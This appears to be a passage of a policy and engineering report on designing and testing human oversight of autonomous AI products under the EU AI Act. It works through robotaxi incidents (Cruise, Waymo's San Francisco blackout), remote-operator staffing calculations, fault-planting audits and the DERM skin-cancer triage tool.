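The contents list that DIN published for prEN 18229-3 names three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Judging by the titles, alert-triggered intervention corresponds to on-call supervision, and continuous monitoring to continuous supervision. The list has no general category for case-by-case review, and only the part on remote biometric identification has a heading about preventing unreviewed outputs. This fits the permissive reading of Article 14, although headings are weak evidence of what the clauses require.

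The first heading on risk management covers identifying risk scenarios. A useful scenario describes how a particular fault leads to an injury. For example, "a camera ages, the program detects less disease each month, and patients with damaged retinas go home" is specific enough to design for, unlike "misdiagnosis", because a designer can ask how long the harm takes and whether the product could detect the fault by itself. The answers largely determine which oversight measure to choose.

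| Time before harm | The product can detect the fault | The product cannot detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than it takes to review cases and act | Retrospective review, or an alert if one is cheap | Retrospective review |
| Shorter than that, but long enough for a person to step in | Alert-triggered intervention | Continuous monitoring |
| Too short for any person | Automatic fallback, with review afterwards | No human measure works, so the maker must redesign the product or restrict its use |

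Most products need several measures. A driverless shuttle should brake by itself for a child in the road, call a person when a lorry blocks the lane, and send engineers records that show whether its brakes are wearing faster than expected. A maker who lists the same measure for every scenario has probably not worked through them.

Whether a product is ready for autonomous use depends on the scenarios in the right-hand column. If a dangerous fault develops over several minutes and only a watching person would notice it, the product needs continuous supervision, whatever its certificate covers. The maker can remove that need by adding a sensor that detects the fault, which moves the scenario into the middle column. The car that mistakes a flooded underpass for a wet road belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, because even a person watching its cameras might have only a few seconds to react.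 Keeping the car away from underpasses in heavy rain would be more effective than hiring someone to watch.

### The time test

A person can prevent harm only if

detection + alerting + understanding + decision + action < time to harm.

All times are measured from the start of the fault. Detection ends when the product or a person registers that something is wrong, and alerting ends when the message reaches someone who can act. That person then has to understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. The draft standard has headings for the reaction timeframe and for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so a designer should expect to document both.

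Research on drivers gives a lower limit for the human response time. A technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and published after a collision in San Francisco, summarises findings that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and in roughly 2 to 3 seconds to an unexpected one at night. Those drivers are already looking at the road, whereas a remote person who answers an alarm first has to find the right vehicle on the screen and work out what its cameras show.

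The two cases below use invented but plausible figures. In one, a car travels at 30 metres per second (about 108 kilometres an hour) with a hazard 90 metres ahead. In the other, a skin-cancer tool wrongly discharges a patient whose prognosis begins to worsen after four weeks.

| Step | Remote person and car | Reviewer and discharged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 second | 4 days until a reviewer opens the case |
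| Alerting | 1 second | 1 day |
| Understanding | 5 seconds | 1 day |
| Decision | 1 second | 1 day |
| Action | 2 seconds | 7 days to bring the patient back |
| Total | 10 seconds | 14 days |
| Time to harm | 3 seconds | 28 days |

The car would travel 300 metres in the ten seconds before the remote person's command took effect. The time available is shorter than three seconds, because it should be measured to the last moment when an action would still work. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop from this speed, which leaves 26 metres, or less than 0.9 seconds, in which to start braking. The remote person would still be too slow if their total were halved to five seconds, so safety has to rest on automatic fallback.

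People can still control the risk in advance by setting a lower speed limit. At half the speed, the car needs only 16 metres to stop, which leaves its sensors and software nearly five seconds to react. The hazard is then six seconds away, which is still too little time for the remote person to respond, so the lower limit helps by making the automatic braking more dependable.

Review passes the test for this patient with two weeks to spare. The steps after detection take ten days, so a reviewer must open the case less than 18 days after the discharge. A monthly review would come too late for many patients. The test also assumes that the reviewer sees this patient's case and recognises the error. If she reads only a sample, the sample will leave out most wrongly discharged patients, and the review will mainly protect later patients by revealing a fault in the product.

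Designers should base the calculation on slow responses, not average ones. A two-minute response on a weekday afternoon is weak evidence of how long a response will take on Christmas night, when the only person on duty is already handling another call.

### Many requests at once

The draft also has a heading for overload, which can make a measure fail even if it normally passes the time test. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, describes how its cars responded in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion.

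Each request for help was sensible on its own, but one event prompted many cars to make it within the same few hours, when the roads were already jammed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is less clear to a designer, since the software's rule for requesting help determines how much work reaches the operations centre.

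A designer can look for these common causes in the list of risk scenarios, such as a power cut, a lost mobile network, or a software update that disrupts every unit at once. Adding staff helps up to a point, but the product can also make fewer requests when it already has a safe answer, put the most urgent ones first, or stop accepting new trips or patients before the queue grows.

### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

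Article 14(4) lists several ways to intervene, and the draft standard has separate headings for disregard, override, reverse and the transition to a safe state. Makers sometimes offer one button and assume it covers all of them. The examples in the table again come from a tool that discharges patients whose moles look harmless.

| Function | Example | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|
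| Disregard: decide without using the output | A doctor refers a patient despite a benign result | Another way to reach a decision, and time before the output takes effect |
| Override: replace the output with another | A nurse changes "discharge" to "refer" | Permission to change the result, and priority over the software |
| Reverse: undo an output that has taken effect | The clinic recalls a patient it has sent home | A record of each output and its consequences, contact details and a free appointment |
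| Stop: end or suspend operation | The clinic suspends all automatic discharges | A control that works when other parts fail, and a safe state to enter |

Disregarding an output is the hardest of these in autonomous use, because the output takes effect before anyone looks at it. A short delay can make this possible. If the tool holds each discharge letter for a day, a doctor who has doubts can change the result before the patient reads it, which is much easier than persuading the patient to return after a reassuring letter.

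An override has to last. If a nurse changes a result, the software must not restore the original when it next processes the file. VDE notes that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on its effects outside the product. Restoring yesterday's database entry takes a second, but it does not recover the month a patient with melanoma has lost, and nobody can undo a car's braking after it happens.

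Designers of a stop control need to decide how much it shuts down. If the only control stops every vehicle in a city, staff may hesitate to use it when a single car behaves oddly. Separate controls for one unit, one site and the whole fleet make an early stop less disruptive. If losing a connection would make a stop necessary, the control should use a different connection, or the product should stop by itself when the connection fails, as German law requires of driverless vehicles.

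In a 2017 accident in Las Vegas, a driverless shuttle had a working emergency stop but no usable override. The attendant on board pressed the stop as a lorry backed towards the shuttle, and the lorry's front tyre hit the stationary shuttle about 11 seconds later. According to *Feds* (2019), a news report on the official investigation, the attendant had considered moving the shuttle manually, but the hand-held controller was in an enclosed space at the end of the passenger compartment, and he said the manual mode was not meant for emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the probable cause to the lorry driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop farther away, and named the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing factor.

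### A stop is only as safe as the state it leads to

The shuttle in Las Vegas had stopped but was still in danger. Stopping a product removes the risks from its own activity, but leaves the risks around it and may add new ones. An insulin pump that stopped would leave a person with type 1 diabetes without insulin, so a fixed background dose is usually a better fallback. A screening program that suspends itself is safe only if patients then go to a specialist who has time to see them. If nobody reviews their photographs, the effect on a patient with disease is much the same as a false negative.

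The most serious example involves a driverless taxi that tried to reach its safe state. At 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In its analysis for Cruise, Exponent used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, but for less than a tenth of a second. It then moved forward to pull over, reaching 7.7 miles per hour and dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). It finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

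Cruise had programmed different responses for different collisions. After a frontal collision like this one, the taxi should have made an emergency stop, but after a side impact it was to pull over, away from traffic. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that supplied the collision system could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the system placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not treat the position as a stopping place. The pull-over resulted from the design and from wrong information about where she was, and Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

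The software never recognised that a person was under the car. The car stopped dragging her because it registered a loss of driving ability when her body resisted its motion and one wheel turned differently from the others.

Remote staff could not have prevented this. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the commissioned reports and found that remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The car began its last stop 5.8 seconds after the impact. If the assistants connected near the end of the five seconds, they would have sent a command only after that stop had begun, even if they reacted as fast as an attentive driver.

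Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote assistants. He points out that a minimal risk condition is, despite its name, only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath. In Baum and Laux's terms, his proposal would make the remote assistant a gate for that one manoeuvre. The time test is then easy to pass, because a stationary car can wait a minute for an answer. In his later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he writes that waiting could have prevented the dragging entirely.

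The objection to waiting is that it blocks the road. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded taxis, and Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned after the San Francisco power cut that hundreds of frozen taxis could block emergency crews in an earthquake or fire. But after a collision, an unnecessary movement can maim someone, which is much worse than delaying traffic with an unnecessary wait.

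Cruise changed the software accordingly. In November 2023 it recalled 950 vehicles and said the taxi would have remained stationary with the update, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Cruise had ceased business operations by the time NHTSA closed the case in January 2025.

A designer therefore has to choose a safe state for each risk scenario, and a default for when the product cannot identify the scenario. Cruise's cars could stop in several ways, from pulling over to halting in the lane, but choosing the right one depended on a correct diagnosis. The default should be the response that does the least harm if it turns out to be the wrong one. The designer also has to decide what the product does if no human responds. A taxi can stay still after a collision and call the emergency services, but a car on a level crossing cannot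 wait long for permission to move.

### Signs of a bad choice

Many unsuitable measures are visible in a supplier's documents or during an hour on site:

- **No time to harm.** The supplier quotes a response time but has never estimated how quickly each fault would injure someone, so nobody can run the time test.
- **Late alarms.** The alarm sounds when a limit has already been passed, and staff can only record the damage. Training will not fix this. The maker has to set an earlier threshold, automate the response or narrow the operating conditions.
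- **Alarms that share the fault.** The product reports errors in its vision using the same vision. A separate signal, like the wheel sensors that finally halted the Cruise taxi, can catch what the main system misses.
- **A stop that staff cannot use.** It is in a locked cabinet, needs a manager's password or appears on a screen that the night shift cannot open.
- **A stop that staff avoid.** Restarting takes half a day, or nobody has arranged where the patients or parcels will go in the meantime.
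- **Too many alarms.** Staff acknowledge them without reading, and the log shows dozens closed within a second or two.
- **Review without a remedy.** Experts find errors every month, but the clinic has no procedure for contacting the patients concerned.
- **An automatic restart.** The product resumes work when the connection returns, although nobody has established why someone stopped it.

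## Staffing the on-call role and testing that it works

An alarm and a stop control protect people only if somebody responds correctly and in time. The on-call supervisor may have little to do for hours and then have to solve a problem that the product could not solve by itself.

### Why rare intervention is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. As the automation improves, the operator gets less practice, and the cases that still reach her become more unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

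Attention declines quickly when little happens. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 per cent of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter afterwards. People also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

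Someone on call avoids much of this problem because she doesn't have to watch, but she starts each case knowing nothing about it. Studies of drivers give an idea of the delay this can cause. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) reviewed earlier experiments in which drivers took about three seconds on average to take back control from an automated car. When they let 26 drivers do so at their own pace in a simulator, the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and drivers who had been reading were typically slower. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control.

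A remote operator has more to catch up on. Clare Mutzenich and colleagues (2021) pointed out that she has not seen the events leading up to the request for help, cannot feel the vehicle move, and has only what the cameras and sensors send her. She may also have been helping a different vehicle a moment earlier.

Politicians have paid more attention to transmission delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven American companies from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds and cited research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Most of these companies' staff only advise a vehicle that drives itself, and for them the seconds it takes to understand the scene matter much more than the delay. The report's finding about bad advice is more worrying. Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous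 guidance, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

People can also lose skills that they no longer use. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

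The study was observational, and lost skill may not explain the whole fall. Doctors who used the AI in the later period found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, also below the earlier rate, so the mix of patients or the workload may have changed too. Still, a hospital whose fallback plan is to return every case to its specialists would be wise to have them keep reading some cases without AI.

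### Shifts, breaks and incentives

The companies' letters to Markey describe how they try to keep remote staff alert. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, uses 12-hour day and night shifts, three or four days in a row. Staff must leave their workstations during breaks, and the company promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts and lets tired agents log out at any time. The system then sends their requests to colleagues.

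A twelve-hour shift seems long for a job in which a difficult request may arrive at five in the morning. Aurora says a lorry must stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. That protects against a slow response but not a wrong one. A buyer can ask for error rates and response times by hour of the shift, which would show whether tiredness affects the work.

According to Waymo's letter, the company measures its agents on correctness and handling time, withdraws their certification at once for a mistake and retrains them before they return. Removing someone who has made a dangerous error is reasonable, but the prospect of losing certification also gives agents a reason not to mention errors that nobody else noticed. Timing them gives them a reason to hurry.

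### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 100 driverless vehicles. Each sends a request for help once every two hours on average, and each request takes a person two minutes to handle. The fleet then sends 50 requests an hour, which is 100 minutes of work, or 1.67 people working continuously. Two people could cover that average workload.

They are not, because requests bunch together. The standard way to estimate the waits is a formula that the Danish engineer Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests arrive independently at random, that their lengths vary randomly around the average and that staff take them in order. If *a* is the workload (here 1.67) and *s* the number of staff, the probability that a request has to wait is

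*P* = *W* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*s*−1)/(*s*−1)! + *W*), where *W* = (*a*^*s*/*s*!) × *s*/(*s* − *a*).

The average wait is *P* divided by the spare capacity. Three people can handle 90 requests an hour, 40 more than arrive. *P* is 0.30, so the average wait is 0.30/40 of an hour, or 27 seconds.

| Staff on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests | Requests that wait more than 30 seconds | Requests that wait more than 2 minutes |
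|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 per cent | 4 minutes 33 seconds | 70 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 3 | 30 per cent | 27 seconds | 21 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 4 | 10 per cent | 5 seconds | 6 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 5 | 3 per cent | 1 second | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

With three staff, most vehicles get an answer at once, but the rest wait 90 seconds on average. A supplier who quotes only the 27-second average omits this longer wait, which affects the vehicles most likely to be blocking a road.

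Now suppose that a power cut multiplies requests tenfold. The fleet makes 500 an hour and three people can handle 90, so the queue initially grows by 410 an hour. Growth then slows because a waiting vehicle makes no further requests. Each moving vehicle makes five requests an hour, so arrivals match the staff's capacity only when 18 vehicles are moving and the other 82 are stopped. Half the fleet gets stuck within about eleven minutes, and each request eventually takes about 55 minutes from start to finish.

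Keeping up with such a surge would take at least 17 people on duty, and no company will pay 14 of them to sit idle the rest of the year. Calling in a reserve takes too long unless its members can start within minutes. If jammed streets also double the time per request to four minutes, three people can handle only 45 requests an hour, which is less than the fleet's normal demand.

The ratio of vehicles to staff is therefore a poor guide to safety. A company with 1,000 of these vehicles and 20 staff has 50 vehicles per person, compared with 33 in the smaller fleet, yet its average wait on an ordinary day is shorter, at about 12 seconds, because random peaks even out in a large fleet. But a power cut affects every vehicle in the area at once. If it multiplied requests tenfold across the larger fleet, 880 vehicles would end up standing still.

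Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time to detect overload. If necessary, it brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. The company has to reduce availability early, because vehicles already on the street still need help after it stops taking bookings.

### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025 tested Waymo's remote staff in much this way. Waymo (2026) gave the timings in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services. Traffic lights began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, their requests for confirmation at dark signals rose well above usual, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended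 the service at about 5.55 pm.

According to Waymo's public account in December, the company introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. Once the fleet had grown, this precaution contributed to congestion.

Waymo at first declined to give regulators figures in public, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but it released some figures three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), described this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, almost two per car. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo fairly objects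 that the total includes stops with ordinary causes, such as traffic, but that doesn't show how long the worst stops lasted.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One blocked bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

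The emergency hotline's failure was more serious. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes on its way to an emergency. Another blocked a fire engine, and a dispatcher who called about it was still on hold ten minutes later.

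At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the emergency hotline, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). A fire crew's call should never have to wait behind a car's request for help with a traffic light. A company can prevent this by reserving separate staff and systems for the hotline, though they will sometimes be idle.

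Waymo also had an earlier warning. SFMTA says that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. The agency admits that its records understate disruption on busy days because staff put helping people before paperwork. It also admits that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

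Waymo has since made two changes that fit the queue calculation, and neither depends on hiring more people. An internal alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, which should shorten the delay between a surge and a suspension from the previous 55 minutes. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may also have to free cars in a particular order, which is hard if each agent deals with one car at a time.

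Opinions differ on whether regulators need to do more. Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its new rules. San Francisco's agencies want every operator to have an emergency plan suited to its fleet size. They also want operators to test the plan with them in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through a scenario, and on the road when a city asks. Missy Cummings of George Mason University also saw a need to regulate how companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

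The city has the better argument. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May 2026 for its procedures during major disruptions and approved the company's expansion in August. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff assessed only whether the updated passenger safety plan met existing requirements. When San Diego's transit agency cited the power cut in a protest, staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. That department sets a 30-second deadline for answering emergency services, but the deadline does not by itself show that a control room can meet it during the next power cut.

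### The staff numbers that companies disclose

Waymo (2026) said on its blog that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. The fleet has since grown, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), a post on a personal blog, put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. Without an equally recent staff figure, nobody outside the company can calculate the current ratio.

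About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and only a specialist team in the United States responds to collisions and deals with the police. If several cars crash in one night, the size of that team matters more than the overall figure of 70.

Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is 1 minute 46 seconds per ride, even if the agents never paused. Waymo says an exchange usually lasts only seconds and that the car resolves most requests itself before anyone answers.

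None of the seven companies would tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles receive help, and Waymo treats its staffing ratio as confidential. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate. Companies may have a legitimate interest in hiding these figures from competitors, but a city or corporate customer can ask for them under a confidentiality agreement. It needs to know how many requests arrive in the busiest hour, how long they take, how many staff are qualified to handle each type of request, and the largest surge the staff have handled.

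### Checklists and experiments

An assessor can examine oversight with a checklist or an experiment, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives examples of both. With a checklist, the assessor might check whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias, trained them in the system's limits and given them a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed errors, intervened when necessary and overrode the right outputs.

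Checklists are inexpensive, and an assessor can repeat them at every site. Experiments measure whether overseers catch errors, but they need specialists in psychology or human–computer interaction, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments, and whether a software update or a change of staff should prompt a new one.

The paper suggests combining the checklist with experiments, perhaps by adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. That would be too lenient, because an ineffective arrangement can clearly pass a checklist. It would be better to use the checklist to reject arrangements with obvious gaps, and then run experiments on every human action that the safety case relies on. For example, if the maker claims that a nurse will notice failing photographs, somebody should test whether nurses notice them.

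Current practice leans towards checking human oversight through paperwork. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of checks. It classes all seven checks on human agency and oversight as process controls rather than empirical tests, including the one on whether an operator can take control at any time. Under technical robustness, by contrast, it lists stress tests and deliberate fault injection. An assessor could use the same techniques to test the people overseeing the system as well as the software.

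In 2025, the year of the power cut, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. It spent several days at one of Waymo's centres, observed training and daily operations, and confirmed that the company followed industry best practice. But Waymo's description of the audit doesn't mention any test with a surge in requests.

### Planting faults

The most direct way to test whether overseers notice errors is to introduce some. An assessor can give reviewers photographs that show known disease but are marked as cleared by the software, or show remote staff a recorded scene in which the vehicle proposes an unsafe manoeuvre. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags.

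Small tests prove little about an overseer's detection rate. If she catches all ten planted faults, her true rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate of at least 90 per cent, she would have to catch 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46.

The faults should also be about as rare as in real work. Wolfe's experiment suggests that overseers will do better when half the cases contain an error than they would in real work. But at one fault per hundred cases, a test with 46 faults requires 4,600 cases. Where that is impractical, the assessor can raise the fault rate and treat the result as the best that the overseers are likely to achieve.

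Planting faults in live use is risky, and AESIA, the Spanish agency, advises against it. Testing during retrospective review is safer because the original decision has already taken effect. A clinic can add old cases with known answers to the reviewer's list, as long as it removes them before anyone contacts a patient.

Assessors should also deliberately give the product bad advice. For example, a tester can act as a remote assistant in a simulator and tell the vehicle to pass a stopped school bus, the kind of mistake that Waymo's car failed to catch. If the safety case assumes that the product will reject dangerous instructions, assessors should test that assumption separately.

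### Drills

A response drill measures the whole response, from the alarm until people are safe. For a vehicle, it ends when the car has cleared the road or the passenger has got out. For a screening program, it ends when the clinic has reached the patient and given her an appointment. Many failures occur late in the response, for example because a telephone number is out of date or the only manager who can approve a shutdown is on a plane.

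Tabletop exercises are good at exposing unclear authority and missing contacts, but they do not show how long the queue of requests becomes. To measure this, a company can replay a day's recorded requests to its actual staff at several times the normal rate, on a training system with no live vehicles. It should have someone ring the emergency line at the same time.

Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and some should be at night and on public holidays. As in the time test, the slowest responses matter more than the average.

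### Reading override rates

Once a product is in use, the easiest figure to collect is how often people override it, but this figure is easy to misread. A very low rate may mean that the product is nearly always right, that staff approve everything, or that overriding takes many clicks and an explanation to the manager. A very high rate may mean that the product is failing, that it is working outside its operating conditions, or that staff distrust a good product.

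Even a moderate override rate can mislead. Suppose that a product gives 10,000 results, of which 200 are wrong, and that two reviewers each have an override rate of 2 per cent. The first overrides 150 wrong results and 50 correct ones, which leaves 100 errors. The second overrides 10 wrong results and 190 correct ones, which leaves 380 errors, nearly twice as many as with no review.

To tell them apart, somebody has to find out whether the product or the reviewer was right. An independent expert can judge a random sample of results without knowing what either decided. The sample has to include results the reviewer accepted as well as those she changed, because any errors she missed are in the results she accepted. The expert's judgements provide estimates of the rescue and wrongful-override rates in the break-even calculation.

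Changes in the override rate are often more useful than its level. If overrides at one clinic double within a week, the camera may have a fault, or a new doctor may have started. Someone should check why before the monthly report comes out.

### What a pass should require

An assessor should fix the pass marks before the test, or the organisation can explain away almost any result. *How to Test for Compliance* warns that, without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. The marks should come from the time test and from the detection rates that the safety case assumes. For the fleet of 100 vehicles, they might look like this:

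| Test | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|
| Noticing planted faults | No more than 1 missed out of 46, if the safety case assumes 90 per cent detection |
| Answering requests | 95 per cent within 30 seconds, in the busiest hour and on the night shift |
| Ten times the usual requests | Every vehicle reaches a safe state without help, and the service stops taking passengers within five minutes |
| Emergency line during the surge | An answer within 30 seconds every time |
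| Dangerous advice | The vehicle refuses every planted instruction |
| Stopping the fleet | The person on duty does it without asking anyone's permission |

The fleet would need five people on duty to meet the target for answering requests, according to the queue calculation. Four would narrowly miss it, and three would leave about a fifth of requests waiting too long. The five-minute limit allows some margin before half the fleet is stuck.

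A pass applies only to the fleet, software and staffing that the assessor tested. If Herger's estimate is right, Waymo's fleet grew by at least a third between February and October 2026, which is enough growth to justify repeating the surge test. The parties need to agree in advance on the consequences of a failure, such as fewer vehicles, a smaller operating area or a return to continuous supervision until the organisation passes.

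## Moving from supervised to autonomous use: medical AI

DERM is a program that examines photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. Its certificate allows it to discharge patients without a doctor seeing the pictures, but the English health service advises hospitals to have a clinician check those discharges at first and to withdraw the check later. It is hard to decide when to withdraw it, because showing that a product rarely misses a cancer requires results from a great many patients.

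### What DERM decides alone

In 2023/24, more than 650,000 people in England were urgently referred for suspected skin cancer, and 120,000 did not get an answer within the 28-day standard, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. About 6 per cent of such referrals turn out to be cancer. The British company Skin Analytics developed the AI system DERM to take some of the patients without cancer out of the queue.

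Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone and upload the picture. According to NICE's *The technologies*, DERM then labels the lesion as a type of cancer or pre-cancer, or as benign. (NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which treatments and products to use.) If the lesion has features of several types, DERM chooses the most serious. An NHS dermatologist reviews cases labelled cancer or pre-cancer online and decides what to do. Patients whose lesions are labelled benign leave the urgent pathway and receive the result with advice to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes.

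DERM therefore acts alone only when it finds nothing suspicious. The optional check, called a second read, is a case-by-case review of those clearances. About a quarter of lesions never reach DERM because it cannot assess them, such as those under a nail, on the sole of a foot or hidden by hair.

DERM has a CE mark as a Class III device, the highest risk class in EU medical device law. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system* calls it the first AI with legal authority to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight. The certificate covers use with or without a second read, so the health service decides whether to keep a reviewer.

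### From research only to conditional use

At first, NICE's committee recommended only more research in its draft guidance, and NICE wanted this to include a comparison of use with and without human review. After complaints that NICE had broken its own procedure, a panel found that the committee had not followed the framework for early assessments. The panel relied on the committee's own discussion rather than a new trial. The committee had already accepted that there was evidence of benefit and that hospitals could reduce the risks.

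NICE published the final guidance, HTE24, on 1 May 2025 and has since renumbered it HTG746. NICE's *Recommendations* allow hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence. During that time, a health professional should review the results of people with black or brown skin, and someone should regularly monitor DERM's performance. Hospitals can add safeguards when necessary, including a second read for everyone. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company fails to produce the evidence.

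NHS England also advised that patients should give informed consent before DERM analyses their pictures. It said a hospital new to DERM should consider starting with second reads, and can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests second reads "for an agreed number of interactions", but gives no number.

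The timetable puts some pressure on the final decision. In its ten-year health plan, quoted in Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the government expects AI triage to be standard practice in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, subject to NICE approval. The three years of evidence gathering end in spring 2028.

### How accurate DERM is

NICE's *Committee discussion* gives the main results. DERM-005, a 2024 study by Marsden and colleagues, compared DERM with teledermatology, in which a dermatologist judges photographs. DERM-003, a 2023 study from the same group, compared DERM with dermatologists who saw patients in person. Thomas and colleagues reported on DERM at two NHS trusts. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears.

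| Study | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, against teledermatology | 94.0 per cent (84.7 to 98.1) | 97.0 per cent (88.7 to 99.5) | 73.3 per cent | 71.9 per cent |
| DERM-003, against face-to-face review | 96.0 per cent (92.6 to 98.0) | 93.8 per cent (90.0 to 96.3) | 45.0 per cent | 77.4 per cent |
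| Thomas and colleagues, two trusts | 96 to 100 per cent | Not compared | 70.1 to 73.4 per cent | Not compared |

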